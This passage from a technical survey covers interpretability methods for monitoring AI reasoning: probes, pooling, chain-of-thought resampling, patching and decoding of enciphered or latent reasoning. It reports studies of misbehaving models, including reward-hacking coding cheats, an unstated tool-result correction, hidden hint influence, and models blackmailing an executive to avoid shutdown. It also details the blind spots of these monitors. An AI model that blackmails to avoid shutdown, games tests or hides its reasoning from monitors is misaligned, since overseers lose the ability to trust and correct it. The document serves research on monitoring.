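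In the Qwen and Llama models, the rhyme is decodable at the line break but apparently not causally relevant there. Later tokens attend to the last word instead. But the patch leaves that word intact, so the near-zero rates establish only that the copy at the line break can't override the original. The model might still use both. The experiment also used only five pairs of prompts. It tracked the rhyme sound, so even in Gemma the line break may hold "rhymes with night" rather than a chosen word.

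Size does not fully explain the differences. *What's the plan?* (2026) found that the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller and older model, can be steered from the line break as well as from the last word, while steering at the line break does not change the rhyme in Llama 3.1 8B. Jacopin tested four models with at most 2.6 billion parameters and found no sign of a plan at the line break. Replacing the whole activation at that position changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. When Jacopin steered at the line break, the inserted word became the first word of the new line, rather than the rhyme, in 703 of 720 samples.

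A model can also plan a rhyme without choosing the earlier words to lead up to it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that steering rhyme features at the end of the first line changes the final rhyme in Qwen-3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. But when the researchers kept the words the steered model had written before the rhyme and switched the steering off, the models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so the steering had hardly shaped those words. "Morning light" is so far the better example of a plan that shapes the words before the rhyme. People building monitors can't assume that a token position that matters in Claude will matter in another model.

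### Which positions to read

The last token before an answer is a good place to read the answer itself. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. At the colon just before the name, the J-lens ranked the candidates in much the same order as the model's final scores, especially in later layers. Earlier reasoning steps may be at other tokens, as in the Tylenol example.

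Sentence ends, line breaks and the closing tags of messages are natural places to look for judgements about the situation, because the Oracle Lens tended to return comments there instead of upcoming text. Tool calls are another natural place to look. In one audit, a model replaced a calculator's wrong result with the right one without saying so. The J-lens readout showed "hiding" at the start of the tool call and "secret" right after the wrong result. The researchers attribute "hiding" to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private, so the word was not evidence of a plan to deceive.

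Gurnee and colleagues gave 40 ordinary coding requests to a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests. They counted words such as "fake" and "secretly" in the readout at three places around the start of the response: the colon after "Assistant", the word "I" when they forced the response to begin with it, and the model's own first 20 tokens, averaged. The signal was strongest at "I" and weaker in the 20-token average. They suggest that the disposition to cheat is tied to how the model represents itself. Forcing the first word changes the response, so a monitor of live traffic would need a separate run to read the signal at "I", whereas the colon is already present in every conversation.

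### Pooling across positions

A monitor usually has to combine activations from thousands of token positions into one score, and the simplest way is to average. With a linear probe, averaging the activations and then scoring the average gives the same result as scoring each token and averaging the scores. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the per-token version, which lets a reviewer see which tokens raised the score.

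Suppose a probe's scores on harmless text vary randomly around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, independently at each of 10,000 tokens. One transcript has a brief, strong signal that adds 5 to the score at 20 consecutive tokens in the middle. Another has a weak signal that adds 0.1 at every token. The table gives the typical pooled score and its standard deviation.

| Pooled score | Harmless | Brief, strong signal | Weak signal throughout |
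|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0 ± 1 | 0 ± 1 | 0.1 ± 1 |
| Average | 0 ± 0.01 | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.1 ± 0.01 |
| Highest token | 3.9 ± 0.3 | 6.9 ± 0.5 | 4.0 ± 0.3 |

The average detects the weak signal easily but barely detects the strong one, while the highest token score does the reverse. The last token's score detects neither. Real scores at neighbouring tokens are correlated, so averaging removes less noise than it does here. The highest score also rises with length even in harmless text, from about 3.2 for 1,000 tokens to 3.9 for 10,000, so a fixed threshold would cause more false alarms on long tasks. Both methods discard the order of events. For example, an average doesn't show whether a model represented "fake" before it edited a file or afterwards, when it noticed the problem.

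In published comparisons, no single way of selecting or combining token activations is always best. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) classified sentences about companies' environmental, social and governance practices. The last token worked best for the environmental task, which was the easiest. For the social and governance tasks, it worked best to take the maximum across tokens separately for each number in the activation, although the resulting vector can mix values from different tokens and match none of them. For vectors that steer a model towards a language, *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) found that averaging across tokens worked better than using the last token, which is often punctuation and may contain little about the language. Punctuation can therefore be a poor place to read a property of the whole text, even if it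 is a good place to read a comment on the situation.

Another option is an attention probe, which learns a weight for each token and classifies the weighted average. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), which builds safety monitors that transfer between models, found that learned weighting did consistently worse than plain averaging, although the two were close when an ordinary probe was trained and tested on the same model. An attention probe has to learn which tokens matter as well as how to classify their average, and if harmful examples are rare, training provides little signal for identifying the few relevant tokens.

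Averaging can also fail to add anything. Researchers often build probes from contrast pairs, such as one claim with two different final tokens, and subtract the activations. Later tokens can't affect earlier ones, so everything before the final token cancels. For a prompt of L tokens, the averaged difference is

(1/L) Σ (h⁺(t) − h⁻(t)) = (h⁺(L) − h⁻(L)) / L

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that, across 5,030 pairs, the difference in averaged activations pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the difference at the last token. The typical prompt had under 20 tokens in one dataset and about 195 in a set of film reviews, so averaging would shrink the same difference roughly ten times as much in the reviews. A probe trained on such averages uses information only from the last token, and its scores partly reflect the length of the text.

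## Finding when a written chain of thought settles the answer

A model can write for pages in a chain of thought before it answers, and an investigator may want to know when the outcome was settled and what settled it. The order of events therefore matters, but pooled scores discard it.

An invented problem illustrates this. Ana buys 5 boxes of 12 pens, gives away 18 pens and shares the rest equally between herself and 5 friends. A small reasoning model has to say how many pens each person gets. It writes ten steps and then answers "7":

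1. Ana buys 5 boxes with 12 pens in each.
2. That makes 5 × 12 = 60 pens.
3. She gives away 18.
4. So 60 − 18 = 42 pens are left.
5. There are 5 friends, so divide by 5.
6. 42 / 5 = 8.4, which is not a whole number.
7. Wait, who is sharing the pens?
8. Ana takes a share too, so there are 6 people.
9. 42 / 6 = 7.
10. Check: 6 × 7 = 42.

The step at which the answer becomes *predictable* from the model's activations can differ from the step at which the model becomes *committed* to it, meaning it would then answer "7" however its reasoning continued. The steps that *caused* the answer can differ from both.

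An early correct prediction is not by itself evidence that the model has settled on an answer, or that what the probe detects causes that answer. Suppose a probe gives "7" a probability of 90% at step 4. The model may already have solved the whole problem internally, or it may have got only as far as 42 but usually go on to count six people. In the second case, the probe can predict "7" because the rest of the text is predictable, but the model would still get the problem wrong if it skipped steps 7 and 8. The probe may also not track the calculation, if it has learned that exercises like this tend to have whole-number answers.

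### A probe score at every token

Running a probe after every generated token produces a *probe trajectory*, a curve of how likely an outcome looks as the text grows. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, used such curves to predict whether a model's final response would be harmful, or its answer to a mathematics problem wrong. At each layer they studied, a small network turns every activation into a vector z. For the score at token t, the probe takes the highest value so far of each number in that vector:

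z̄(t) = max z(i), over all tokens i ≤ t

A final classifier combines the numbers from each layer into one probability of harm. This probability can still fall as the text grows, because some of the numbers may lower it. A second classifier then uses the shape of the probability's curve over the text, including its average, slope, fluctuation and final value.

The researchers tested seven open models on prompts that might elicit harmful responses. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

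| What predicts a harmful response | Score |
|---|---|
| Probe on the last token only | 72.0% |
| Probe on the average over tokens | 91.3% |
| Probe on the maximum over tokens | 92.5% |
| Language models reading the chain of thought | 66% to 88%, depending on the reader and the model |

Predictions from single tokens are poor, and they also fluctuate too much to form a useful trajectory. The probability computed from the last token alone changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next.

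The shape of the curve helped most where the ordinary probe did badly. In the 34 combinations of model, training data and test data where that probe scored below 70%, the trajectory classifier added 21.7 points on average. Part of this gain came from correcting probes that were wrong more often than right. On one unfamiliar set of prompts, the probe for Gemma-4-12B scored 30.7% and the trajectory classifier scored 80.2%. Reversing the probe's verdicts would have given 69.3%, so the curve added less information than the gain suggests.

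Misleading chains of thought matter most for safety. In 3% to 12% of samples, depending on the model and dataset, the chain of thought and the response differed in harmfulness. With a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of harmless cases, the ordinary probe and the trajectory classifier each caught only about 40% of these mismatches, which is still useful as a backup to a text monitor.

Predictions of harm improved steadily as the model wrote more, but predictions of mathematical errors were nearly as good after the first 5% of the chain of thought as after all of it. Chrabąszcz and colleagues take this to mean that unstable reasoning becomes apparent almost at once. A simpler explanation is that the probe detects hard problems, on which the model will probably make a mistake. For five of the seven models, the curves also gave no advantage when the researchers trained on one set of mathematics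 problems and tested on another, which would be surprising if the curves captured a general sign of faulty reasoning.

### Predicting an unsafe response before the model finishes

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, studied open reasoning models whose training in mathematics and science had weakened their refusals. Mixed signals in these models' text make it hard to judge. In one case, a model wrote that a request was illegal and that it should not respond, then gave the harmful instructions anyway.

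The researchers trained a linear probe on the last layer's activation at the end of the chain of thought and compared it with methods that read the text. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of harmful requests. Each score is the F1 for identifying safe responses, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms.

| Test set | Linear probe | Best text-based method | Random guessing |
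|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 69.1 | 52.1 | 27.0 |
| SORRY-Bench | 71.1 | 52.0 | 24.4 |
| HarmBench | 73.7 | 65.0 | 33.1 |

On a smaller sample, GPT-4.1 and seven computer science graduate students also did worse than the probe. Students who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who had seen none, apparently because they came to rely on irrelevant cues such as length. For two other models, however, text classifiers matched or beat the probe when scored across all possible thresholds.

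To test how early a model's final response can be predicted, Chan and colleagues cut each chain of thought after every sentence and had the model respond from there. A probe's F1 for predicting the final response rose roughly linearly, from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end, so much of the signal comes from the prompt. Probes trained to predict the model's immediate response also predicted its response dozens of sentences later, and did so better than probes trained to predict that later response. This suggests that a model's inclination to comply or refuse tends to persist, but it does not establish that the inclination is fixed, because the experiment did not try to change it. The researchers also acknowledge that the link between activations and response may be only a correlation.

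### From predictable to committed

One step towards measuring commitment is to interrupt the model and make it answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning Theater* at successive points in the reasoning of two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At the same points, they used an attention probe to predict the model's final choice and asked another language model whether the text so far indicated an answer.

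On MMLU, where many questions only require recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, while the text monitor caught up much later. On the harder GPQA questions, all three began near chance and improved together. For R1, the average gap between the probe's and the monitor's accuracy slopes was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, with gaps of 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA.

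Boppana and colleagues describe the MMLU pattern as performative reasoning, in which a model keeps writing as if undecided. The forced answers are stronger evidence for this than the probe alone, because they show that the model could already produce its eventual answer. In 215 of 522 R1 responses, the probe's confidence in the final answer started at 90% or higher and never fell below 90%. Asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change.

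Even so, high confidence from the probe doesn't mean the model has committed to an answer. On a question about printing an item in Python 3, the probe became 90% confident in an answer that would be right for Python 2. At step 38 the model considered the difference between the versions, and both its text and the probe's prediction switched to another option. A monitor that treated 90% confidence as final would have recorded the wrong answer.

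Expressions of doubt in the text give some indication of whether the answer is still open. Reconsiderations, sudden realizations and backtracking occurred 0.045 times per step in less confident responses and 0.020 times per step in confident ones. They occur often enough in confident responses that a written "wait" does not prove uncertainty. They also did not reliably come just before or just after a shift in the probe's prediction.

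A system can use the probe to stop a model early. On MMLU, Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 when the probe's confidence reached 95% and used the probe's answer, which saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. On GPQA, an 80% threshold saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. So, at least on average, most of the omitted text wasn't needed to get the answer right.

A stricter test of commitment is to have the model continue many times from the same point. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) counts a model as converged when more than 98% of its continuations give the same answer. In the pens problem, that would probably happen at step 9. Convergence can be abrupt. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) reports single tokens that switched GPT-3.5 from low to high confidence in an answer.

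In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Bigelow and colleagues found that activations during a chain of thought predict the whole distribution of answers the model might still reach. They also found that steering the activations changes the final answer more easily at tokens where the model is more uncertain. The steering result is the most direct evidence here about whether a model has committed to an answer, because it tests whether steering can still change that answer.

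### Replacing a step and letting the model continue

Forced answers can also measure a step's importance, by comparing the model's answers just before and just after it. But this method misses steps that set up a calculation whose result comes later. Bogdan and colleagues therefore resample. They have the model write 100 continuations that keep step i and 100 that start again from just before it. Among the second group, they keep those in which the new step means something different, and define

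importance(i) = KL(answers after a different step ‖ answers after the original step)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is 0 if they are identical. The researchers call the most influential steps *thought anchors*. They applied the method to 20 responses that a 14-billion-parameter model gave to difficult mathematics problems. Calculations had the largest effect on forced answers, whereas plans and expressions of doubt had the largest effect under resampling.

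A response to a problem asking how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has shows why. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model's initial reasoning led toward 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. The chance of a correct answer fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal. Forcing the model to answer at that point showed no improvement, because it had not yet calculated anything.

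Resampling can also miss an idea's effect, because the model often writes the removed idea again a few sentences later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore resamples repeatedly until the idea stays out of the text. The number of attempts measures the idea's *resilience*, and the change in the outcome once it is gone measures its effect.

They applied this to a scenario in which an AI system can blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Four reasoning models sometimes wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" before blackmailing the executive. These sentences were the easiest to eliminate, taking one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the decision, with a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail had larger effects. A monitor would be right to flag the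 remark about survival, but an investigator who quoted it as the motive would probably be wrong about its effect on the decision. The experiment can't rule out that a self-preservation motive acts through the activations without being written down.

### Why editing the text often changes nothing

Researchers can also write the replacement sentence by hand, which takes less compute. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences to discourage blackmail, 24.5% had no visible effect on the surrounding plan. The figure was 11.4% for sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated itself in that context. The model's own sentences also changed the final decision more, and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

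Reasoning models are good at recovering from edits to their chain of thought. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) made seven kinds of edit at five points in the reasoning of nine open models. The edits included paraphrases, random characters, Wikipedia passages, false mathematical facts and wrong steps. In most cases, the majority of eight continuations still reached the right answer. Models recovered less well from early edits, and larger models recovered better. The study included only problems that every model had originally solved, so recovery is likely to be less reliable on harder ones.

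Recovering from random characters or misleading steps could make the chain of thought more than 200% longer. The models often recovered after phrases such as "let me check". Paraphrasing the earlier reasoning removed many of these expressions of doubt. It also made the rest of the reasoning shorter but less accurate, even though the paraphrase was meant to preserve the meaning.

If editing a reasoning step doesn't change the answer, that is weak evidence that the original step was unimportant. The model may have used the step and replaced it after the edit, much as backup attention heads compensate when another head is removed.

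Transplanting text avoids some of this trouble because the text comes from the same model. Macar and colleagues used it to study hints that change an answer without appearing in the chain of thought, a problem shown in Anthropic's 2025 experiment. They took 40 responses in which a hint had led a 14-billion-parameter model to a wrong answer it never attributed to the hint. They copied the first part of each response into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue it 100 times.

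As more text was copied, the model gave the hinted answer more often. The increase was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to backtrack. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint. A hint can therefore affect the answer through a chain of thought that never mentions it, and there may be no single step for an investigator to find.

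### Deleting steps and scoring the rest

Resampling takes a lot of compute. The responses in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Sampling 100 continuations from each sentence of an average response means generating about 14,400 continuations, or roughly 30 million new tokens if the completed responses are as long as the original.

AttriCoT, a method from Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, generates no new text. It deletes one sentence at a time and measures how much less likely the model finds each later sentence of the original response. One forward pass over the remaining text gives the probability of every token, so a single deletion yields effects on all later steps. AttriCoT then fits a linear model for each step t:

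average log-probability of step t ≈ γ(t) + Σ β(s→t) × present(s)

Here present(s) is 1 if sentence s is in the text and 0 if not, γ(t) is a constant, and β(s→t) is the importance of s for t. If the fit has no penalty on large weights, β(s→t) is the drop in t's log-probability when s is removed. With S sentences in the problem and T in the response, the method takes S + T forward passes, plus one for the original text if its probabilities aren't already stored. This is about 150 passes for a typical response in *Thought Anchors*.

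To evaluate the rankings, Wei and colleagues deleted each method's highest-ranked sentences and measured how much less likely the later text became. On a set of school mathematics problems, AttriCoT scored 3% to 19% higher than the stronger version of a method from *Thought Anchors*, which blocks attention to one sentence at a time. Its score was 1.4 to 2.3 times that of the best language model asked to rank the sentences. The test suits AttriCoT, since both delete text and measure log-probability. Deleting single sentences also misses redundancy. In the pens problem, steps 9 and 10 both contain the number 7, so deleting only one would leave the number in the other, and neither step would appear to matter much. Deleting pairs of sentences reveals the redundancy, but a linear model can't represent it.

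Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, instead ask which steps the model needs. They look for a short selection of steps from which the model reaches the correct answer in at least four of five attempts. The selection must also be text the model might plausibly have written, which excludes a bare statement of the answer.

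They removed steps one by one, starting with those ranked least important, and compared three ways of ranking them across five models and two sets of mathematics problems.

| Source of the ranking | Share of steps that remained |
|---|---|
| Gradients, which estimate each step's influence on later ones | 18% to 31% |
| Random order | 22% to 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the text | 31% to 43% |

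Smaller values are better. Ranking by gradients beat random order in nine of the ten comparisons, usually by only a few points. Gemini's ranking did worse than random order in all ten, so what looks important to a careful reader is a poor guide to what the model's answer depends on.

The researchers then trained probes to tell necessary steps from removable ones, using only the activations at each step. The probes were right at least 80% of the time, compared with at most 60% for Gemini and 50% for guessing. The activations already carry this information when the model finishes a step, before it writes the later steps that depend on it.

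The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they had training examples while Gemini had none, and because the researchers left out borderline steps. But text classifiers trained on the same task also did worse than the probes. Probes on one model's activations predicted which steps a second model needed about as well as probes on the second model's own activations. The signal therefore seems to reflect what a capable model can infer from the reasoning so far, and need not be something only the model that wrote the reasoning knows.

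### Testing whether the answer depends on the written steps

All these methods change the text. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, use a form of activation patching to test whether the answer depends on activations at the positions where the reasoning stands. They run the model with and without a chain of thought. At one layer ℓ, they copy activations from the run without it into the reasoning positions of the other run and measure the fall in the log-probability of a reference answer y:

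D_reasoning(ℓ) = log P(y | original run) − log P(y | patched run)

Any patch may disrupt the model, so they repeat this with the same number of randomly chosen positions outside the reasoning, average over several draws, and call the result D_control. Negative values count as 0. The mediation index is

index(ℓ) = (D_reasoning − D_control) / (D_reasoning + D_control)

The index is set to 0 if the control has the larger effect or if both effects are tiny. *Bypass* is 1 minus the index. For example, if patching the reasoning lowers the log-probability by 2.0 and patching random positions lowers it by 0.5, the index is (2.0 − 0.5) / (2.0 + 0.5) = 0.6 and bypass is 0.4.

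The researchers tested eleven mostly small models on questions that require several facts. These are some of the results:

| Model | Average index over all layers | Average share of layers with an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-mini-MoE-instruct | 0.123 | 27% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.082 | 13% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.056 | 8% |
| phi-4 | 0.007 | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.000 | 0% |

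Average bypass ranged from 88% to 100%. On a test of common misconceptions, the index was close to 0 for almost every question. On school mathematics, the index tended to be higher for problems with longer calculations, which is consistent with models relying on written reasoning when they need it.

The index behind these percentages is an average over layers, so a model that reads its reasoning in a narrow band of layers gets a low score even if the answer depends on it completely. The percentages therefore don't show that 88% to 100% of answers were independent of the reasoning. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues point out that once attention has carried a result from the reasoning to another position, patching the reasoning positions at later layers has no effect. A high index is good evidence that the answer depends on the written steps, but a low one can mean either that the model didn't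 use the chain of thought or that it had already read it. The published layer profiles also cover only 20 questions each, and two models, phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B, have identical results in every column, which looks like a copying error.

### One solution, several answers

Applied to the pens problem, the methods could plausibly give the following results. The details are invented.

| Method | Result | Reason |
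|---|---|---|
| Probe trajectory | Step 4 | The predicted probability of "7" first reaches 90% |
| Forced answers | Step 8 | When stopped before this step, the model rounds 8.4 to 8; after it, the model answers 7 |
| Resampling | Step 7 | Without the doubt, most continuations keep dividing by 5 |
| Agreement among continuations | Step 9 | More than 98% now end in 7 |
| Smallest sufficient selection | Steps 4 and 8 | The model needs only the 42 pens and the 6 people |
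| AttriCoT | Step 10, weakly | It contains the nearest copy of 7, but step 9 contains another |
| Patching the reasoning positions | A band of layers | The method patches all ten steps at once |

All of these could be correct. A monitor can use the first row because it has to warn early and with little compute, but doesn't have to explain why the warning is right. If the monitor must also steer the model, it has to act before the continuations agree, while steering is still likely to work.

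An explanation of the answer would start with step 7, where the reasoning changed course, and steps 4 and 8, which supplied the information the model needed. The probe's result at step 4 would still be worth checking, because the model might have already found the answer 7 internally and written the remaining steps without relying on them. An investigator could change the activations at step 4 along the direction the probe reads and see whether the final answer changes, using a random change of the same size as a control.

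## Recovering reasoning that is enciphered or never written in words

The ten steps of the pens problem are in plain English, so an investigator can delete or replace them one at a time. That isn't possible if the written reasoning is unreadable or the model writes none. Readouts from activations might recover the reasoning in these cases, but to test them researchers need to know which steps the readouts should contain. They didn't know this for the competition problems in Hu and Greenblatt's evaluation, because nobody knew how the models had reached their answers. Other researchers have therefore trained a model to reason in a cipher they can reverse, and have used problems with checkable steps to study models that calculate in their activations.

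### Reading English beneath a cipher

In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model to write its chain of thought in ROT-13 and its answers in English. ROT-13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A, so "spider" becomes "fcvqre". They trained the model on 85,500 of the original model's responses, with the reasoning enciphered.

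The test consisted of 50 questions that each take two intermediate steps. For example, to name the capital of the first female American astronaut's home state, the model has to identify Sally Ride and then California. The model answered 72% of the questions correctly. Allowing for misspellings, its deciphered reasoning named the right person in 73.5% of cases and the right state in 83.7%.

An enciphered word usually takes several tokens, and when the model was partway through one, the logit lens often returned the corresponding English word. The lens's accuracy was low at layer 40 of 80, peaked around layer 58 and then fell, as expected if the last layers produce cipher text. The model represents the concepts earlier. Fang and Marks built probes from activations on names in plain English, and these probes best matched enciphered passages about the same people at around layer 20.

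To turn the readouts into a transcript, they used three steps:

1. Take the logit lens's top token at every position of the enciphered reasoning, at one layer, and drop repeated words.
2. Tell a small language model that the result is a corrupted transcript, and have it write a readable version.
3. Have a larger model compare this version with the deciphered reasoning and score the similarity from 0 to 10.

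Transcripts from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40. Averaging over layers 54 to 62 barely helped, but discarding words that the lens gave a low probability helped considerably. The raw output at layer 58 is already fairly clear, with phrases such as "need find out where Roosevelt was born".

Fang and Marks call the method unsupervised because it never uses the cipher, but they used the known translation to choose the layer. Someone facing an unknown code would have to choose the layer by how readable the output looks. That would probably have worked here, since most of the output at layer 40 is fragments.

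The rewriting step adds its own errors. For a question about the secretary of state in 2009, the deciphered reasoning and the lens output both named Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama. The lens also returned "Cond" near the start, and the rewritten version had Condoleezza Rice in office under George W. Bush. "Cond" may be a correct reading of a name the model considered but never wrote, since Rice held the post until January 2009. The scoring can't credit this because it compares the transcript only with what the model wrote. In another case, a remark that Sally Ride flew in the 1980s became a statement that she was born in 1951, which is true but was not in the model's reasoning. An investigator should keep the raw words next to the readable version.

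### A code with no English behind it

ROT-13 is a favourable case for the logit lens because each enciphered word stands for one English word, and the fine-tuning made only a limited change to a model that already reasoned in English. The easiest thing for the model to learn was probably to keep computing with English words and encipher them in the last layers, so the logit lens can read them just before they are converted. Fang and Marks acknowledge that their training may have favoured this solution. They expect that a code that arose on its own would more likely come from reinforcement learning, and it might not map onto English so neatly.

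Training might gradually give a model a private shorthand in which one odd word stands for a whole plan. METR has reported that GPT-5 used words like "marinade" in its reasoning for unclear reasons. If the model never translated such a word into English internally, the lens might return only the word itself or fragments. A probe for a concept chosen in advance could still work, as the probes at layer 20 did. The ROT-13 result is therefore good evidence about codes that a model translates from English, but weak evidence about other codes.

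### Models that feed activations back as input

Latent reasoning models dispense with written steps altogether. Instead of converting the final activation into a token for the next input, they pass the activation itself on:

e(t+1) = g(h(t))

Here h(t) is the final-layer activation at latent step t, e(t+1) is the input at the next position, and g either leaves the activation unchanged or applies a small learned network. After a fixed number of latent steps, often six, the model resumes producing tokens and writes its answer. The main advantage is reduced computation, because six latent steps can replace dozens of written tokens. An activation can also hold much more information than the choice of one token.

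Two designs dominate the research. Coconut (2024) starts with a model that writes out its reasoning steps and replaces them in stages with latent steps until no written ones remain. CODI (2025) trains one model to solve problems with either written or latent steps, and trains its activation just before the answer in latent mode to be closer to the matching activation in written mode. Both designs use readable worked solutions as training data, which makes their latent steps more likely to be readable too.

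### Latent steps the model does not need

If a model would give the same answer without its latent steps, decoding them can't explain the answer. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) first checked whether models needed these steps. They trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 small and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, then cut the latent reasoning short. On two sets of logic puzzles, which ask whether an invented creature belongs to an invented category, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latent steps. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed 47% to 98% of their steps to reach the same answer.

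They also replaced each latent step with its average over many problems, which removes anything specific to the problem at hand. Accuracy on the logic puzzles changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. On school arithmetic, the latent steps mattered:

| Model | Arithmetic accuracy | Change with averaged latent steps, in points | Share of latent steps used before the answer stops changing |
|---|---|---|---|
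| Coconut, GPT-2 small | 33.1% | −26.0 | 69% |
| CODI, GPT-2 small | 42.2% | −31.5 | 54% |
| Coconut, Llama 1B | 35.7% | −5.8 | 23% |
| CODI, Llama 1B | 56.0% | −25.0 | 38% |

Unused latent steps are common in other models too. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) swapped Coconut's latent steps between exam questions and found that few answers changed, whereas swapping written reasoning changed many more. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) tested four models that reason about images. For each model, at least one way of replacing the latent steps with uninformative ones left accuracy roughly the same.

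These findings undermine the well-known claim that Coconut explores several paths at once and gradually concentrates on the right one. Its developers based this claim on probabilities read from the latent steps on logic puzzles. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, the leading candidate in those readouts is the model's final answer, which it can already give before any latent step.

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) added a control model that went through the same training stages as Coconut but used fixed learned tokens instead of the activations that Coconut feeds back. The control showed the same search-like pattern. It solved 95.4% of the puzzles with these tokens and 95.6% without them. The readout therefore showed which answer the model favoured, but not that a search had produced it. On arithmetic, the control's readouts matched the known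 intermediate results more often than CODI's did. These findings matter less for monitoring, which requires the intermediate result and not an account of how the architecture produced it.

### Searching for a known solution

Because the logic puzzles failed the first check, Dilgren and Wiegreffe decoded only the arithmetic problems. In one problem, the model must work out how long Carmen spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. When they applied the logit lens to Coconut's latent steps, 30, then 40, then 70 ranked first at successive points.

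To check this at scale, they wrote a search that works backwards from the answer through the top ten tokens at each latent step, requiring the inputs of every calculation to appear before its result. For Coconut on GPT-2 small, the search found a complete valid solution in 65% of correctly answered problems. Allowing numbers from the question as inputs raised this to 93%. For the other three models, this raised the rate from 8–17% to 65–71%, so these models mostly encode results and take the original numbers from the prompt.

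Solutions borrowed from other problems turned up only 2% to 8% of the time, even with five chances each, so the lists are not so broad that any solution would turn up in them. The search also misses some real solutions. In one problem, the model apparently added three numbers in a single step, but every listed solution added only two at a time.

Recovery gets worse as problems get longer. For Coconut on GPT-2 small, the recovery rate on correctly answered problems fell from 99% with two steps to 38% with five. For CODI on the same model, it fell from 85% to 20%. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) found a similar limit on a different task. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe's summary, CODI encoded the intermediate values of short chains but not the middle values of longer ones, and it computed the last step only at the answer.

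### Recovering steps without knowing the solution

An investigator usually has no worked solution to search for. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method takes the top number at each latent step, lists the calculations that could have produced it, and tests each one by changing a number in the question. If the model used that calculation, the readout should change to the result the calculation gives with the new number.

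In one problem, Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer, and the question also contains the number 10. A latent step showed 17, which could be 22 − 5 or 5 + 22 − 10. The correct calculation, 22 − 5, passed all three tests, and the other passed one. Changing 22 to another number x can't distinguish them, because x − 5 and 5 + x − 10 are always equal. Passing a single test is therefore weak evidence for a calculation.

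The method verified a full solution for 93% of Coconut's correct answers on GPT-2 small when each step needed only one success in three. It verified 67% when each step needed three out of three, which is the more convincing figure. These rates come from 460 problems chosen because their numbers were all different and each fitted in one token. For Coconut on the larger Llama model, the rate was up to 49 percentage points lower. The small loss with averaged steps suggests that this model hardly uses its latent steps, which may partly explain the lower rate.

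The method verified solutions less often for wrong answers than for right ones, by up to 62 percentage points for Coconut on GPT-2 small, so a verified solution is some evidence that the answer is right. Suppose, for example, that a model solves 100 of 300 problems, and the method verifies a solution for 90 of the 100 it gets right and 60 of the 200 it gets wrong. An answer with a verified solution is then right 60% of the time, and one without is right about 7% of the time, so in this example a missing solution is more informative than a verified one. Some of this link may only reflect difficulty, since longer problems are harder to decode and presumably harder to solve.

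The readouts can also help explain a mistake. In another problem, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100. The question is how much she had at the start. The answer is 100 − 40 = 60, but Coconut answered 140. Its latent steps showed 40 and then 140, with 60 further down the list, so it had apparently added the allowance instead of subtracting it. The descriptions of competition problems almost never revealed an error this clearly.

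### Replacing a latent step

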